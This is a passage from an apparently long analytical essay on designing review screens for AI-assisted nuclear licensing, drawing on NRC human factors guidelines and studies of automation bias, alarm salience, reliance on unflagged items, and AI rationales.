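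Designers need to know which work will be automated before they design the screen. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), or NUREG-0711, covers this decision for power plants. According to Adam Stein's *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), it calls for an explicit justification for automating a function, an evaluation of the monitoring that people will have to do, and a demonstration that they can take over when the automation fails. Stein, who works on nuclear energy at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation, proposes applying the same discipline to the regulator's own use of AI.

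The companion that sorts sections of an application into three bins is a reasonable candidate. It would be justified by the hours it saves. Monitoring would have to include the sections it proposes for the least scrutiny, because otherwise nobody would discover a difficult section placed there. Showing that staff can take over may be the hardest part. The NRC is losing its most experienced people, so even a tool that works well could fail this test if nobody left could sort the sections without it.

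### An AI finding on one requirement

An invented example makes the guidelines easier to judge. Requirement 212 concerns radiation doses to workers who handle fuel. A tool proposes the finding "met" and cites section 5.3 of the application, but the calculation in that section uses a plant layout from before the applicant moved a wall. The simplest screen would show only the requirement, the word "met" and a button to accept the finding.

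The table lists what eight guidelines would add. Two come from Section 14, on degraded equipment and data, because it covers the quality of displayed information in more detail than Section 9 does. Every row involves some inference, since the NRC wrote the guidelines for plant operators. The last column shows how much more inference each row requires.

| Guideline | Feature of the screen | Support in the wording |
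|---|---|---|
| 9.1-6, Inputs to Processes | A list of the documents the tool used, with their revision dates | Strong: the criterion covers inputs and their data quality |
| 9.7-6, Alert to Situation Beyond COSS Capabilities | A notice that the tool could not interpret the layout drawing | Strong |
| 9.7-5, Indication of Certainty | A degree of certainty in the finding, with the reasons for it | Strong, though the criterion does not mention testing the figure against results |
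| 9.3-6, Support for Operator Queries | A link from each reason to the passage behind it | Partial: the basis of a recommendation is in the criterion, but the link is an inference |
| 14.3-1, Identify Information Source | Different marks for the applicant's words, the tool's calculations and its conclusion | Partial: the NRC's categories are user-entered, sensed, derived and synthetic information |
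| 14.3-4, Unvalidated Data | "Not checked" beside a citation that nobody has compared with its source | Partial: the original concerns instrument data |
| 9.1-9, Current Reliability | The tool's record on requirements of this type | Partial: the NRC's example is a colour code for operating conditions |
| 9.5.2-3, Identify Valid Options | Options to accept, reject, question the applicant or leave the matter open, with the consequences of each | Weak: the original concerns pauses in an automatic task |

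This screen would give the reviewer two chances to catch the mistake. The list of inputs shows an early revision of the layout drawing, and she may know that a later one exists. She can also see from the notice about the drawing that the tool reached its finding without checking the geometry. Both features work even if the tool doesn't detect that the calculation is wrong, so they are more dependable than a warning that relies on the tool detecting the error. They still help only if the reviewer looks at them and understands how a wall affects the dose.

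The marks for information sources would be especially useful in a summary. In a plant, flow out of a tank may come directly from a sensor, while flow into it may be calculated from the change in level. The NRC wants operators to be able to tell these apart because one faulty sensor can distort every value computed from it. A summary also mixes sources. "The dose is 3 units, below the limit of 5, so the requirement is met" might combine a number from the applicant, a limit from a regulation and a conclusion from the model, all in the same typeface.

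An accurate reliability display would be harder to build. The NRC suggests green when the situation matches the automation's design conditions, yellow when it departs from them, and red when people can no longer rely on the automation. The designer of a water-level controller knows the range of pressures and flows in which it works. No one has established such a range for a language model reading safety analyses, so the display would have to use past results, which accumulate slowly. If experts had checked 20 of the tool's findings on dose requirements and found one error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true error rate would run from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, which is too wide to justify any of the three colours.

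The certainty figure has a similar weakness. The NRC's example is a scale from -1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). On that scale 0.9 is not a 90 per cent probability, although a hurried reader might well take it for one. There is also some evidence that such figures don't help. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions in a simplified ship simulation. Telling participants beforehand which features of the situation the aid used made them follow it more and perform better. In a second experiment, showing confidence estimates next to the aid's recommendations brought no benefit.

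The Department of Energy may soon have a review interface on which to try the guidelines. Nuclear News reports that the department's team has near-term priorities that include a dedicated tool for documenting and resolving discrepancies in AI-assisted licensing documents.

### Tests of transparency in the simulator

Much of Section 9 is based on the idea that people do better when they can see what the automation is doing. Human factors researchers call this transparency, but engineers in some other fields use the word for the opposite, calling a remotely controlled robot transparent when the operator can forget that it is there. Skraaning and colleagues therefore call the first kind "seeing-into" transparency and the second "seeing-through" transparency.

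Skraaning and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can happen when designers choose the wrong kind of transparency. The aircraft's MCAS function adjusted the flight controls automatically. They conclude from correspondence between the developers and the regulator that the developers deliberately designed MCAS to stay out of the pilots' sight. They regard the aircraft's fatal accidents as partly a failure of transparency design.

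The most relevant experiments on seeing-into transparency come from nuclear control-room research. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. Two of the studies made small, local automation visible, including controllers, protections and interlocks, which block an action until some condition is met. In the other study, an automatic system took control of the plant to carry out procedures, and separate displays showed what this "agent" was doing.

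Transparency appeared to improve human performance in both studies of local automation, but not in the study of automated procedures. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency can compensate for the effects of hidden automation on individual components, but they warn designers not to assume that this benefit extends to agents.

This is stronger evidence than most laboratory work on the subject because it comes from professional crews in a simulator. The contrast is difficult to interpret, though, because the automation took on a larger task at the same time as the information about it moved to separate displays. Crews may be unable to usefully follow a system that is working through a whole procedure, or they may have had too little attention to spare for another display. The second explanation would fit guideline 9.8-3, under which designers should integrate information about automation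 into the user's main interface to reduce the effort of monitoring it.

A reviewing tool could fall on either side of this divide. Comparing one number with one limit is a small, local task, and showing the comparison would probably help. Reading a chapter, choosing the relevant passages, applying a requirement and drafting a finding is much more like executing a procedure. In that case, a panel headed "how the tool reached this conclusion" might give the reviewer more to read without improving her judgement.

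A more encouraging review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), covered 17 experiments from safety-critical fields and found an overall trend in favour of transparency. The trend held when people responded to a machine's proposals, roughly as a licensing reviewer does, and it came without extra mental workload. Results varied with the task, the type of agent and how closely designers had integrated the information into people's main displays. But nine of the experiments were military and only one was nuclear, and a commander considering a proposed drone route has much less evidence to consult than a reviewer does.

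The experiments also differ in what they count as transparency. Eight of the 17 used the same model, in which an interface shows an agent's current state at the first level, then its reasoning, then the outcomes it predicts. Skraaning and colleagues examined attempts to validate this model and found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels. More transparency sometimes improved performance, but not consistently from one level to the next, and effects on workload were mostly weak. They judged it premature to treat the model as validated. A tool maker's promise of "a transparent AI" therefore says little about what the tool will provide.

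Jamieson and Skraaning are sceptical that the level of automation, from manual work to full autonomy, can predict how people will perform. In a reply to another researcher, Kaber, they write that human factors models have been little use in predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies. If models developed for control rooms do not predict well even there, a regulator has good reason to test a reviewing tool on its own reviewers before relying on the guidelines.

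### From the control room to document review

The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency thought the nuclear industry's knowledge of how people make decisions during operations could be a basis for setting expectations of AI. Stein agrees that this knowledge is a sound foundation, but he points out that the NRC uses its human factors guidance to judge the systems of applicants and licensees, and that the guidance does not cover how the agency conducts its own reviews.

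Checks on data transfer rather well. Under guideline 14.3-2, designers should validate data before displaying it, and one method the NRC describes is to compare readings that physics connects. The heat a reactor's coolant carries away is

P = m × c × ΔT

where P is the power, m the coolant's mass flow rate, c its specific heat and ΔT its temperature rise through the core. Suppose an owner applies to raise a reactor's power by 5 per cent and leaves the flow unchanged. With c roughly constant, the temperature rise must also go up by about 5 per cent, say from 32 to 33.6 degrees. A section that still uses 32 degrees is probably left over from the old analysis. Ordinary software can make this comparison once someone has located the numbers, and the reviewer can repeat it on paper.

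The guidelines that call for speed transfer poorly to licensing review. Under guideline 9.1-3, "Status-at-a-Glance Functionality", operators should be able to determine the automation's status very rapidly. This makes sense for someone watching a reactor who may have to act within minutes. A licensing reviewer has weeks, and a green tick that she understands at a glance may convince her that she need not open the section. Even when the NRC recommends letting users question a system, in guideline 9.3-6, its reason is that operators will not use recommendations they can't understand. It is worried that people will ignore a good aid. Section 9 mentions well-calibrated trust, but none of its 58 guidelines suggests that a person should reach a view before seeing the machine's.

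Control-room operators also get feedback from the plant that a document cannot give a reviewer. If operators accept a wrong diagnosis, the water level or pressure will often soon be inconsistent with it. In Parasuraman and Manzey's loop, people return their attention to the evidence when they notice a failure. A reviewer who accepts a wrong finding may see no sign of the error for years, and by the time a fault appears in the plant, nobody may connect it with the finding she accepted. The loop would then keep increasing her readiness to rely on the tool, with very little to interrupt it.

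Stein acknowledges that slow review offers protection because reviewers have time to think, several people look at an important application, and written reasons leave a record that others can challenge. But he argues that these protections can weaken without anyone noticing. Over months or years, reviewers may get so used to a reliable tool that they take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. They may also rely on it to read long, dense submissions, and gradually lose the skills needed to catch its errors. When a team shares responsibility, each member may assume somebody else has checked. Written reasons offer little protection if reviewers copy them from the tool.

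Stein's example of an organisation in which this happened is the US Army, with its Patriot missile system. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. Stein relies on a later analysis that found unwarranted trust in the classifications and attributed it to development, training and organisational culture as well as to the crews. The case supports his claim that an institution can train its people to oversee a system in name only. It is much weaker evidence about slow review, because the crews had very little time and could not ask the aircraft for more information.

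The same problem affects much of his argument. Stein did not measure nuclear reviewers, and he acknowledges that direct evidence is limited because the uses are still emerging. He describes his contribution as anticipatory. His account of habituation over months and years cites reviews of a literature that he says comes mostly from time-critical settings. The mechanisms are plausible, and the habits could form before there is proof. But no one yet knows whether a licensing reviewer's checking declines, or how quickly.

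Stein proposes five controls:

1. A qualified reviewer makes an independent first judgement on safety-significant findings before seeing the AI's output.
2. The tool displays its uncertainty, assumptions and known limits prominently.
3. Every finding is traceable to the requirement, document or fact on which it depends.
4. Staff regularly carry out some reviews without AI.
5. Named people are responsible for each judgement, and managers monitor behaviour such as how often reviewers accept findings and whether they notice seeded errors.

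The recommendations to display uncertainty prominently and make findings traceable are close to what Section 9 already contains, and a designer could apply both to the screen for requirement 212. Section 9 also has a precedent for regular practice without AI, since the NRC notes that operators of highly automated plants can take tasks back during quiet periods to stay proficient in case the automation fails. None of the 58 guidelines covers independent first judgements or personal responsibility, and a screen can't provide these unless the agency also changes how it organises its reviews.

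Stein also wants the interface to make recommendations less salient than the evidence, and cites NUREG-0700 among his sources, but Section 9 of that document offers little support. Its guidelines discourage needless interruptions and call for alerts in proportion to the attention an event needs, but the only feature they recommend making "highly salient" is the automation's current mode.

Restricting independent first judgements to safety-significant findings is sensible, because these judgements take as much time as the tool was supposed to save. But someone has to decide which findings are significant before anyone has reviewed them. If the NRC left that decision to the companion tool that sorts findings, the tool could wrongly sort a significant finding as minor, and the finding would then skip the independent judgement meant to catch the error.

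## Prominent flags and the meaning of silence

When a tool sorts findings by importance, it shows the ranking through colour, position and list order. These features influence which sections the reviewer opens first and which she never opens, and they can mislead her even if every word on the screen is true.

### How a display directs a search

Salience is how strongly part of a display draws attention compared with what surrounds it. A red line stands out on a page of black text, but not when it is one of forty, so making some items more salient makes the others less so.

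Section 4 of the NRC's control-room guidelines covers alarms. Designers may show an alarm's priority by colour, position, shape or special symbols, and the NRC considers colour and vertical position especially effective. It also recommends flashing signals. In a list of messages, the highest-priority ones should go at the top, and a symbol beside the text should flash rather than the text itself. An alarm within a larger diagram should stand out. In the NRC's illustration of two water tanks, a yellow box surrounds the level that is in alarm.

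A review tool that followed this advice might show its 37 flagged requirements in red at the top of the screen and collapse the other 363 under a heading. Reviewers would then not see the dose calculation based on an outdated plant layout unless they expanded the list.

This arrangement suits a control room better than a licensing review. A plant has too many parameters for people to watch, so they need alarms to know where to look. An alarm normally stays off because a reading is within a set limit, but a language model might leave a requirement unflagged because the evidence is adequate, because it misinterpreted the evidence, or because it never processed the relevant page.

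Marks also draw attention away from unmarked items. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned air vehicle while searching for targets camouflaged in terrain. The display cued some of the targets, and the cues were right either 100 or 75 per cent of the time. The cues helped participants find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. More realistic images made participants rely more on reliable cues, though the realism did not make the cues more accurate.

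If this pattern holds for documents, improving a tool's accuracy could make reviewers more likely to neglect what it doesn't mark. The experiment was small, and its participants searched images rather than reading an argument at their own pace. In licensing, the nearest equivalent of an unexpected target is a type of problem the tool doesn't look for, such as the radionuclides missing from a plant owner's list.

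The distance between the mark and the evidence also matters. For *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer gave students a visual detection task with a warning indicator to help them. He varied how valid the warnings were and how far they appeared from what the students had to judge. The students partly adjusted to the warnings' validity, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. They found invalid warnings particularly hard to ignore when the warning and the evidence formed a single display.

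A coloured highlight over the applicant's words is a display of this kind. It saves the reviewer from matching a flag to a passage, which helps with a 200-page file, but it also makes it harder for her to read the passage as she would have without the highlight.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the system raises a flag, while reliance is treating an item as safe because the system raised no flag. A reviewer might do both, opening every flagged section and nothing else, or neither, if she has given up on the tool.

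Reliance on a tool's silence is harder to observe than responses to its flags. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler describe this reliance in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* as a tendency not to act as long as no alert comes. A computer log can show how many flags a reviewer opened and how many she rejected. But if she did nothing in an unflagged section, the log is blank whether she relied on the tool, ran out of time or had already read the section on paper.

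The NRC recommends that control rooms use a "darkboard", an alarm panel on which, when the plant is at full power, no alarm is lit unless it needs the operator's attention. This works only if operators can take an unlit alarm to mean that the condition it monitors doesn't need their attention.

In principle, false flags should lower compliance because they make each flag less believable, and missed problems should lower reliance on silence for the same reason. A tool that raises many false flags may even deserve more trust when it is silent, because a low cut-off for flagging lets fewer problems through.

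### How often a flag is right

How believable a flag is depends on the application as well as the tool. Let p be the proportion of requirements that are unmet, H the tool's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is

pH / [pH + (1 - p)F]

and the share of unflagged requirements that are in fact unmet is

p(1 - H) / [p(1 - H) + (1 - p)(1 - F)]

In the invented case, H is 0.90, F is 0.05 and 20 of the 400 requirements are unmet, so p is 0.05. Suppose the next applicant is more careful and leaves only two unmet, so p is 0.005. The tool is the same, and the numbers are averages over many such applications.

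| | 20 unmet requirements | 2 unmet requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 18 | 1.8 |
| False flags | 19 | 19.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 8% |
| Unmet requirements without a flag | 2 of 363 | 0.2 of 378.3 |
| Chance that an unflagged requirement is unmet | 1 in 182 | 1 in about 1,900 |

The tool distinguishes met from unmet requirements equally well in both columns. But a reviewer of the better application would open about 22 flags to find fewer than two problems, and could easily decide that the tool was useless. The NRC warns in its guideline on alarm setpoints that operators become less likely to respond if many alarms are false, especially when their work is mentally demanding. A reviewer who gets used to dismissing flags on good applications may keep doing so on a poor one.

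Given these figures, she should still open every flag. She would make about 11 needless checks for every real failure she found, which is worthwhile if a check takes half an hour and a failure could expose workers to excessive radiation. Writing to the applicant about every flag without checking it first would be much harder to justify. Compliance in document review therefore needs two measures, because a reviewer may readily open flags but be slow to agree with them.

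She also has less and less reason to doubt the tool when it flags nothing. Only one unflagged requirement in about 1,900 is unmet, so she could read unflagged sections for years without finding a failure. Yet if the tool misses each failure independently, it will miss at least one in 19 per cent of applications with two unmet requirements.

The tool's maker could reduce false flags by raising the cut-off. Under the bell-curve model introduced earlier, with the same sensitivity, the hit rate would have to fall from 0.90 to about 0.57 for 49 per cent of flags on the better application to be correct again. The reviewer would see only two or three flags and would probably take them seriously, but the tool would miss more than two in every five failures.

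### A test with false alarms and misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) tested whether people keep the two responses separate. In the study, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials.

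One group had no aid, and a second had an aid that made no mistakes. The third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but announced only eight of the 40 failures. The two faulty aids were each right in 60 per cent of trials, and the experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

False alarms lowered compliance, as expected, but misses did not. Students whose aid raised false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds, but they kept watching the gauge when the aid was silent, and overlooked only 5 per cent of the failures it didn't announce.

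False alarms also made students rely less on the aid's silence. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But even in silent trials, they kept the target centred less well than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were still checking the gauge. They were also worse at telling failures from non-failures, with a d' of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for students whose aid missed failures and 3.03 for those with no aid.

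Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The alarms may have interrupted the students too often, or the students may have watched the gauge to be ready for the next alarm. False alarms may also be easier to notice than misses, leading people who encounter many of them to conclude that the aid is bad at everything. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

The false alarms in this experiment were realistic for a review tool. The aid that gave false alarms raised 72 alarms, of which 40, or 56 per cent, were right, compared with 49 per cent of flags in the invented case. The misses were much less realistic. The other faulty aid was wrong 44 per cent of the time when it was silent, compared with only about half a per cent for the review tool. The screen also turned green or red after each trial to show the students whether they had been right, so they could learn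 how reliable the aid's silence was.

A licensing reviewer rarely gets such feedback on misses, so she would mostly see the tool's correct flags and its false ones. If she reacted like the students, the false flags might make her a little more careful with unflagged sections, which would be useful in a safety review.

### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

Professionals reading mammograms were less wary when software marked nothing. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied software that marks possible abnormalities on a scan. The tool was known to be sensitive to cancers, but it averaged about two marks per case, so readers were used to many false marks. In an earlier British trial, the marks had made no significant difference to readers' average performance.

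That trial included few cancers the software had missed, so Alberdi and colleagues put together a harder set of 60 cases. Thirty had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of these, leaving nine unmarked and marking 11 only in the wrong places. Twenty trained readers judged the cases with the marks. They recalled far fewer of the cancer cases for further tests than expected, so the researchers gave the same cases without marks to 19 other readers.

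| Type of case | Correct decisions with marks | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no mark (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no mark (18) | 94% | 88% |

The biggest difference was in the cancers the software didn't mark. Readers who could see its output recalled 21 per cent of them, less than half as many as readers who couldn't. But they also recalled fewer healthy people whose scans had no mark, so the absence of a mark had some benefit.

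On cases with no mark, readers with the software were somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy cases (d' of 0.75, versus 1.07 for readers without it). They also needed considerably more evidence before recalling anyone (c of 1.18, versus 0.64). These are rough signal detection estimates based on group averages.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked scans less thoroughly, or that they may have seen something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark to mean it was harmless, although the software's designers meant it to help readers find abnormalities, not interpret them. A licensing reviewer who drops a sound objection because the tool has raised no flag makes much the same mistake as the second group. Either mechanism could produce the pattern in the table, but they call for different remedies. Making a reviewer open every section would help only if she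 had stopped searching.

The study has weaknesses. The researchers planned the comparison group afterwards, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the scans. Without these, the gap for unmarked cancers remained, at 33 versus 54 per cent, but only five unmarked cancers were left. Half the cases had cancer, far more than in real screening.

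The software also missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about 30 per cent in the earlier trial, and nobody told the readers. A licensing reviewer could face something similar if a tool did well on familiar reactors and badly on a new design, and she might not notice the change. Only ten of the 20 readers completed a questionnaire afterwards. Five of those ten said the marks had been more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting.

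A study of everyday screening found a different kind of harm. Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined more than 429,000 mammogram results, as Patient Care Online reports in *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes*. After clinics introduced this type of software, readers wrongly suspected cancer more often and biopsies rose by 20 per cent. Most radiologists disputed the findings, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, though prominent critics of the study also worried about misuse of the software. The absence of flags may well have misled readers in the clinics too, but extra biopsies are much easier to count than cancers that readers missed because of the software.

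The software in these studies is about twenty years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to results with current tools. A more accurate tool would miss fewer cancers, but reviewers would also be more likely to believe there was no cancer when it flagged nothing.

### Changing the display

Designers can make flags more informative by grading them. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested alarms that conveyed how likely a problem was, using colour in one version and synthetic speech in another. They found that these alarms could help people divide their attention between two tasks without necessarily adding to their workload.

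The tool in the invented case could show a strong flag when its evidence passed a higher cut-off that only 1 per cent of met requirements exceed. With 20 unmet requirements, the model gives about 18 strong flags, 79 per cent of them right, and about 19 weak flags, 19 per cent of them right. The strong flags would show the reviewer where to start, but the weak flags would include three or four real failures. If she learned to skip the weak flags, she would miss those failures as well as the two without a flag.

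A grade can also mean different things for different applications. With only two unmet requirements, 27 per cent of the strong flags would be right, so a label such as "probably unmet" would be true of one application but not the other. A designer who wanted the label to express probability would need to estimate before the review began how many requirements were unmet.

The NRC grades alarms by urgency and importance to safety, not by how likely they are to be true. It also recommends that each coding technique, such as colour, represent only one dimension. If red meant both "serious" and "probably right", a doubtful flag about a large radiation dose and a near-certain flag about a missing page number might have the same colour. A reviewer should usually check the flag about the dose first, so colour could show importance while a number or a word showed likelihood.

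A display can help a reviewer interpret silence by showing what the tool searched and what it didn't. Grading flags doesn't help with this. The NRC recommends considering alarm tiles in fixed positions for the most important alarms, partly because operators can scan them quickly. An unlit tile also shows them which condition the system is supposed to be monitoring. A message list typically contains only active alarms, so a condition missing from the list may be normal or may not be monitored. Alarm panels can also fail. The NRC issued a notice in 1993 about unrecognised losses of control-room alarms, and it wants operators to be alerted promptly when the alarm system stops working.

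A review tool could adapt this by showing all 400 requirements in a fixed grid, with separate symbols for "flagged", "searched" and "not searched". Reviewers might read "searched" as "met", which would strengthen the reliance the grid was supposed to reduce. Describing the search precisely would be safer. For the dose calculation, the note might be "compared the stated dose with the limit; did not check the plant layout". The reviewer could then see what she still had to check.

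Designers could also give flags and evidence equal visual weight. Stein would go further and make recommendations less prominent than the evidence, whereas the NRC wants alarms to be prominent, probably because operators have far less time than licensing reviewers. Equal weight seems reasonable for licensing, perhaps with the applicant's text in the centre and flags of the same size and colour in the margin. Meyer's finding about proximity suggests that keeping flags out of the text would also make false ones easier to ignore. But none of the experiments described here tested such a layout.

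Designers could also hide the marks until the reviewer asks for them. The NRC describes three ways of handling less important alarms. Filtering removes them, which can deprive operators of information they need. Suppression keeps them available on request, but retrieving them is extra work. Dynamic priority coding shows them all, ranked according to the current situation, but operators still have to pick out what matters from a crowded display. The NRC would allow filtering only for alarms with no current operational significance, and few flags on a safety application are likely to meet that condition.

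If the tool suppressed its marks, a reviewer who forgot to ask for them would lose its help entirely. The NRC anticipates this problem and says that operators should not have to remember to request alarms that the system has suppressed automatically. A licensing tool could instead reveal its marks once the reviewer had finished a section, which would also let her form her own view first. Asking people to look at the evidence first may not be enough. The mammogram readers had instructions to examine the films in the normal way before turning to the software's output.

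Making flags less prominent risks causing reviewers to overlook true ones, but they may still miss fewer failures overall if they read more of the other sections. Suppose 18 of 20 failures are flagged. With prominent flags, the reviewer confirms all 18 but reads nothing else, so she misses the other two. With quieter flags, she overlooks one flag in ten but reads all the other sections, where she finds 80 per cent of the failures on her own. She now misses an average of about 0.4 unflagged failures and 0.4 flagged ones, or 0.8 in total instead of two.

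If the less prominent flags don't lead her to read more, she misses all 1.8 failures whose flags she overlooked and the two that had no flag, nearly twice as many as before. Making flags less prominent therefore makes sense only if reviewers have time to read the unflagged sections and do so.

The NRC sets no figure for how far designers should reduce the number of alarms. It tells them to evaluate the alarm system with operators, including in situations with many alarms or a heavy workload. A similar test of a review tool should include some failures that the tool doesn't flag, because if it flagged every failure, the most prominent flags would almost certainly look best.

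## Conclusions, evidence, confidence and explanations

A flag's position and colour affect whether a reviewer looks at a requirement, but what she reads there affects whether she accepts the finding. A tool can present a single analysis as a verdict, a description of what it found, evidence for and against, a confidence value, a written rationale or links to sources. Each form includes only part of what the tool extracted.

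Requirement 212, on radiation doses to workers who handle fuel, shows how much information can get lost. Suppose the tool has extracted a dose of 3 units from section 5.3 and a limit of 5 units. It has also found that the calculation uses revision B of the plant layout, which predates the applicant moving a wall, and that a revision D appears elsewhere in the application, but it can't interpret drawings.

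| Form | What the screen shows | What the reviewer learns about the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Met" | Nothing |
| Description of the situation | "Stated dose 3, limit 5. Calculation uses layout revision B. Latest layout: revision D." | The calculation is older than the current layout |
| Evidence for and against | "For: dose below limit. Against: layout revised since the calculation." | The same, and that it counts against the finding |
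| Confidence value | "Met, 90 per cent" | Something may be wrong, but not what |
| Written rationale | "The applicant calculates a dose of 3 units by an established method. This is well below the limit of 5, so the requirement is met." | Nothing |
| Links to sources | "Met", with links to section 5.3 and the regulation | Something, if she opens section 5.3 and notices the revision letter |

Either a rationale or a description could include or omit the revision, but an omission is harder to notice in a paragraph that reads as a complete argument than in a list with a labelled entry for the layout.

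### Instructions and descriptions

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder tested a "smart icing system" for aircraft. A status display showed pilots where ice had formed, while a command display gave them instructions for dealing with it. The researchers also varied whether the system was right, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether pilots used the autopilot.

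Accurate information from either type of display improved pilots' handling of the ice. Inaccurate information made their performance worse than at baseline, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields, including medicine and process control, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

A likely reason is that a description leaves the pilot to work out the response. Ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane can call for opposite control movements, so a pilot who knows only where the ice is has to decide which movement to make, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should. Similarly, a licensing reviewer who reads that the calculation uses revision B must decide whether the wall affects the dose, a question she can skip if the screen shows "accept".

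Unlike the reviewer, though, the pilots were under time pressure. A description also protects her only against mistakes the tool makes after getting the facts right. If the tool misread the revision letter as D, the status line and the verdict would both be wrong.

### How much evidence people ask for

A recommendation can change people's judgements without changing how many they get right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in the UK word puzzles with misleading clues. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. One group had no help. Three groups received a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One of these groups saw only the recommendation, another also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the third also had a tool for exploring alternative interpretations. A fifth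 group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation.

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or sensitivity, but they did in criterion. People without help had a cautious criterion of 1.16. A bare recommendation lowered it by 0.19, a recommendation with alternatives by 0.21, and one with an explanation by 0.34. The group given evidence but no recommendation did not differ significantly in criterion from people without help. That group took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people given a bare recommendation.

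The consequences for a safety review could be serious. Suppose a tool that proposes "met" shifts a reviewer towards accepting a requirement by the same 0.34. Without the tool, the first hypothetical reviewer finds 16 of the 20 unmet requirements and queries 38 of the 380 met ones. With the tool, and with her sensitivity unchanged, she would find about 14 and query about 20. Her correct judgements would rise from 358 to about 374, so a manager who measured accuracy would see an improvement even though she would miss about two more unmet requirements.

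Some of the shift that Benk and Miller call a hidden bias may have been reasonable, because the participants began with a very high criterion and moved towards zero. If the simulated AI reported themes more often than the participants did, following some of its answers would also have lowered their criterion without changing how they weighed the words. The finding that knowledge of the task gave no protection comes from members of the public who knew more about such puzzles, not from professionals.

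A recommendation may also discourage people from leaving a question open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people could always decline to answer. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, whether they asked for the advice or were shown it. They gave correct answers about a third as often, yet their confidence nearly doubled.

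The fall in accuracy isn't surprising, since all the advice was wrong. The participants' reduced willingness to say "I don't know" matters more here, because a licensing reviewer can formally say it by sending the applicant a question. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones restored some of that willingness, but participants still declined to answer less often than people without AI. A screen with only "accept" and "reject" would give reviewers no way to say they don't know.

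### Written rationales

Doubts about AI explanations predate tools that write them in fluent prose. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients from case descriptions between April 2022 and January 2023. Ordinary AI predictions with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by about nine points with them, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

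These explanations highlighted the information the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of it was plainly irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could therefore see evidence against the prediction, but they had to recognise it as such. A licensing reviewer who saw the line "layout revision B" would have to do the same.

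Written rationales add to this problem because they can persuade reviewers. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 experiment in which 228 people screened real applications from 48 health projects against five criteria. The researchers were from Harvard, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. Some criteria were factual, such as whether a project had at least a prototype, and others were matters of opinion, such as whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Screeners worked without AI, with GPT-4's verdict on each criterion, or with its verdict and a rationale. All screeners had the full application and a 2.5-minute timer.

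Screeners agreed with the AI's verdicts 54 per cent of the time when they could not see them. Agreement rose to 73 per cent when they saw the verdict alone and 75 per cent when they also saw a rationale. The rationale had a larger effect on rejections that rested on opinion, where the verdict alone raised the rejection rate by 20.3 points and the verdict with a rationale raised it by 31.8. On factual criteria the rationale made no significant difference, and specialists and students responded similarly.

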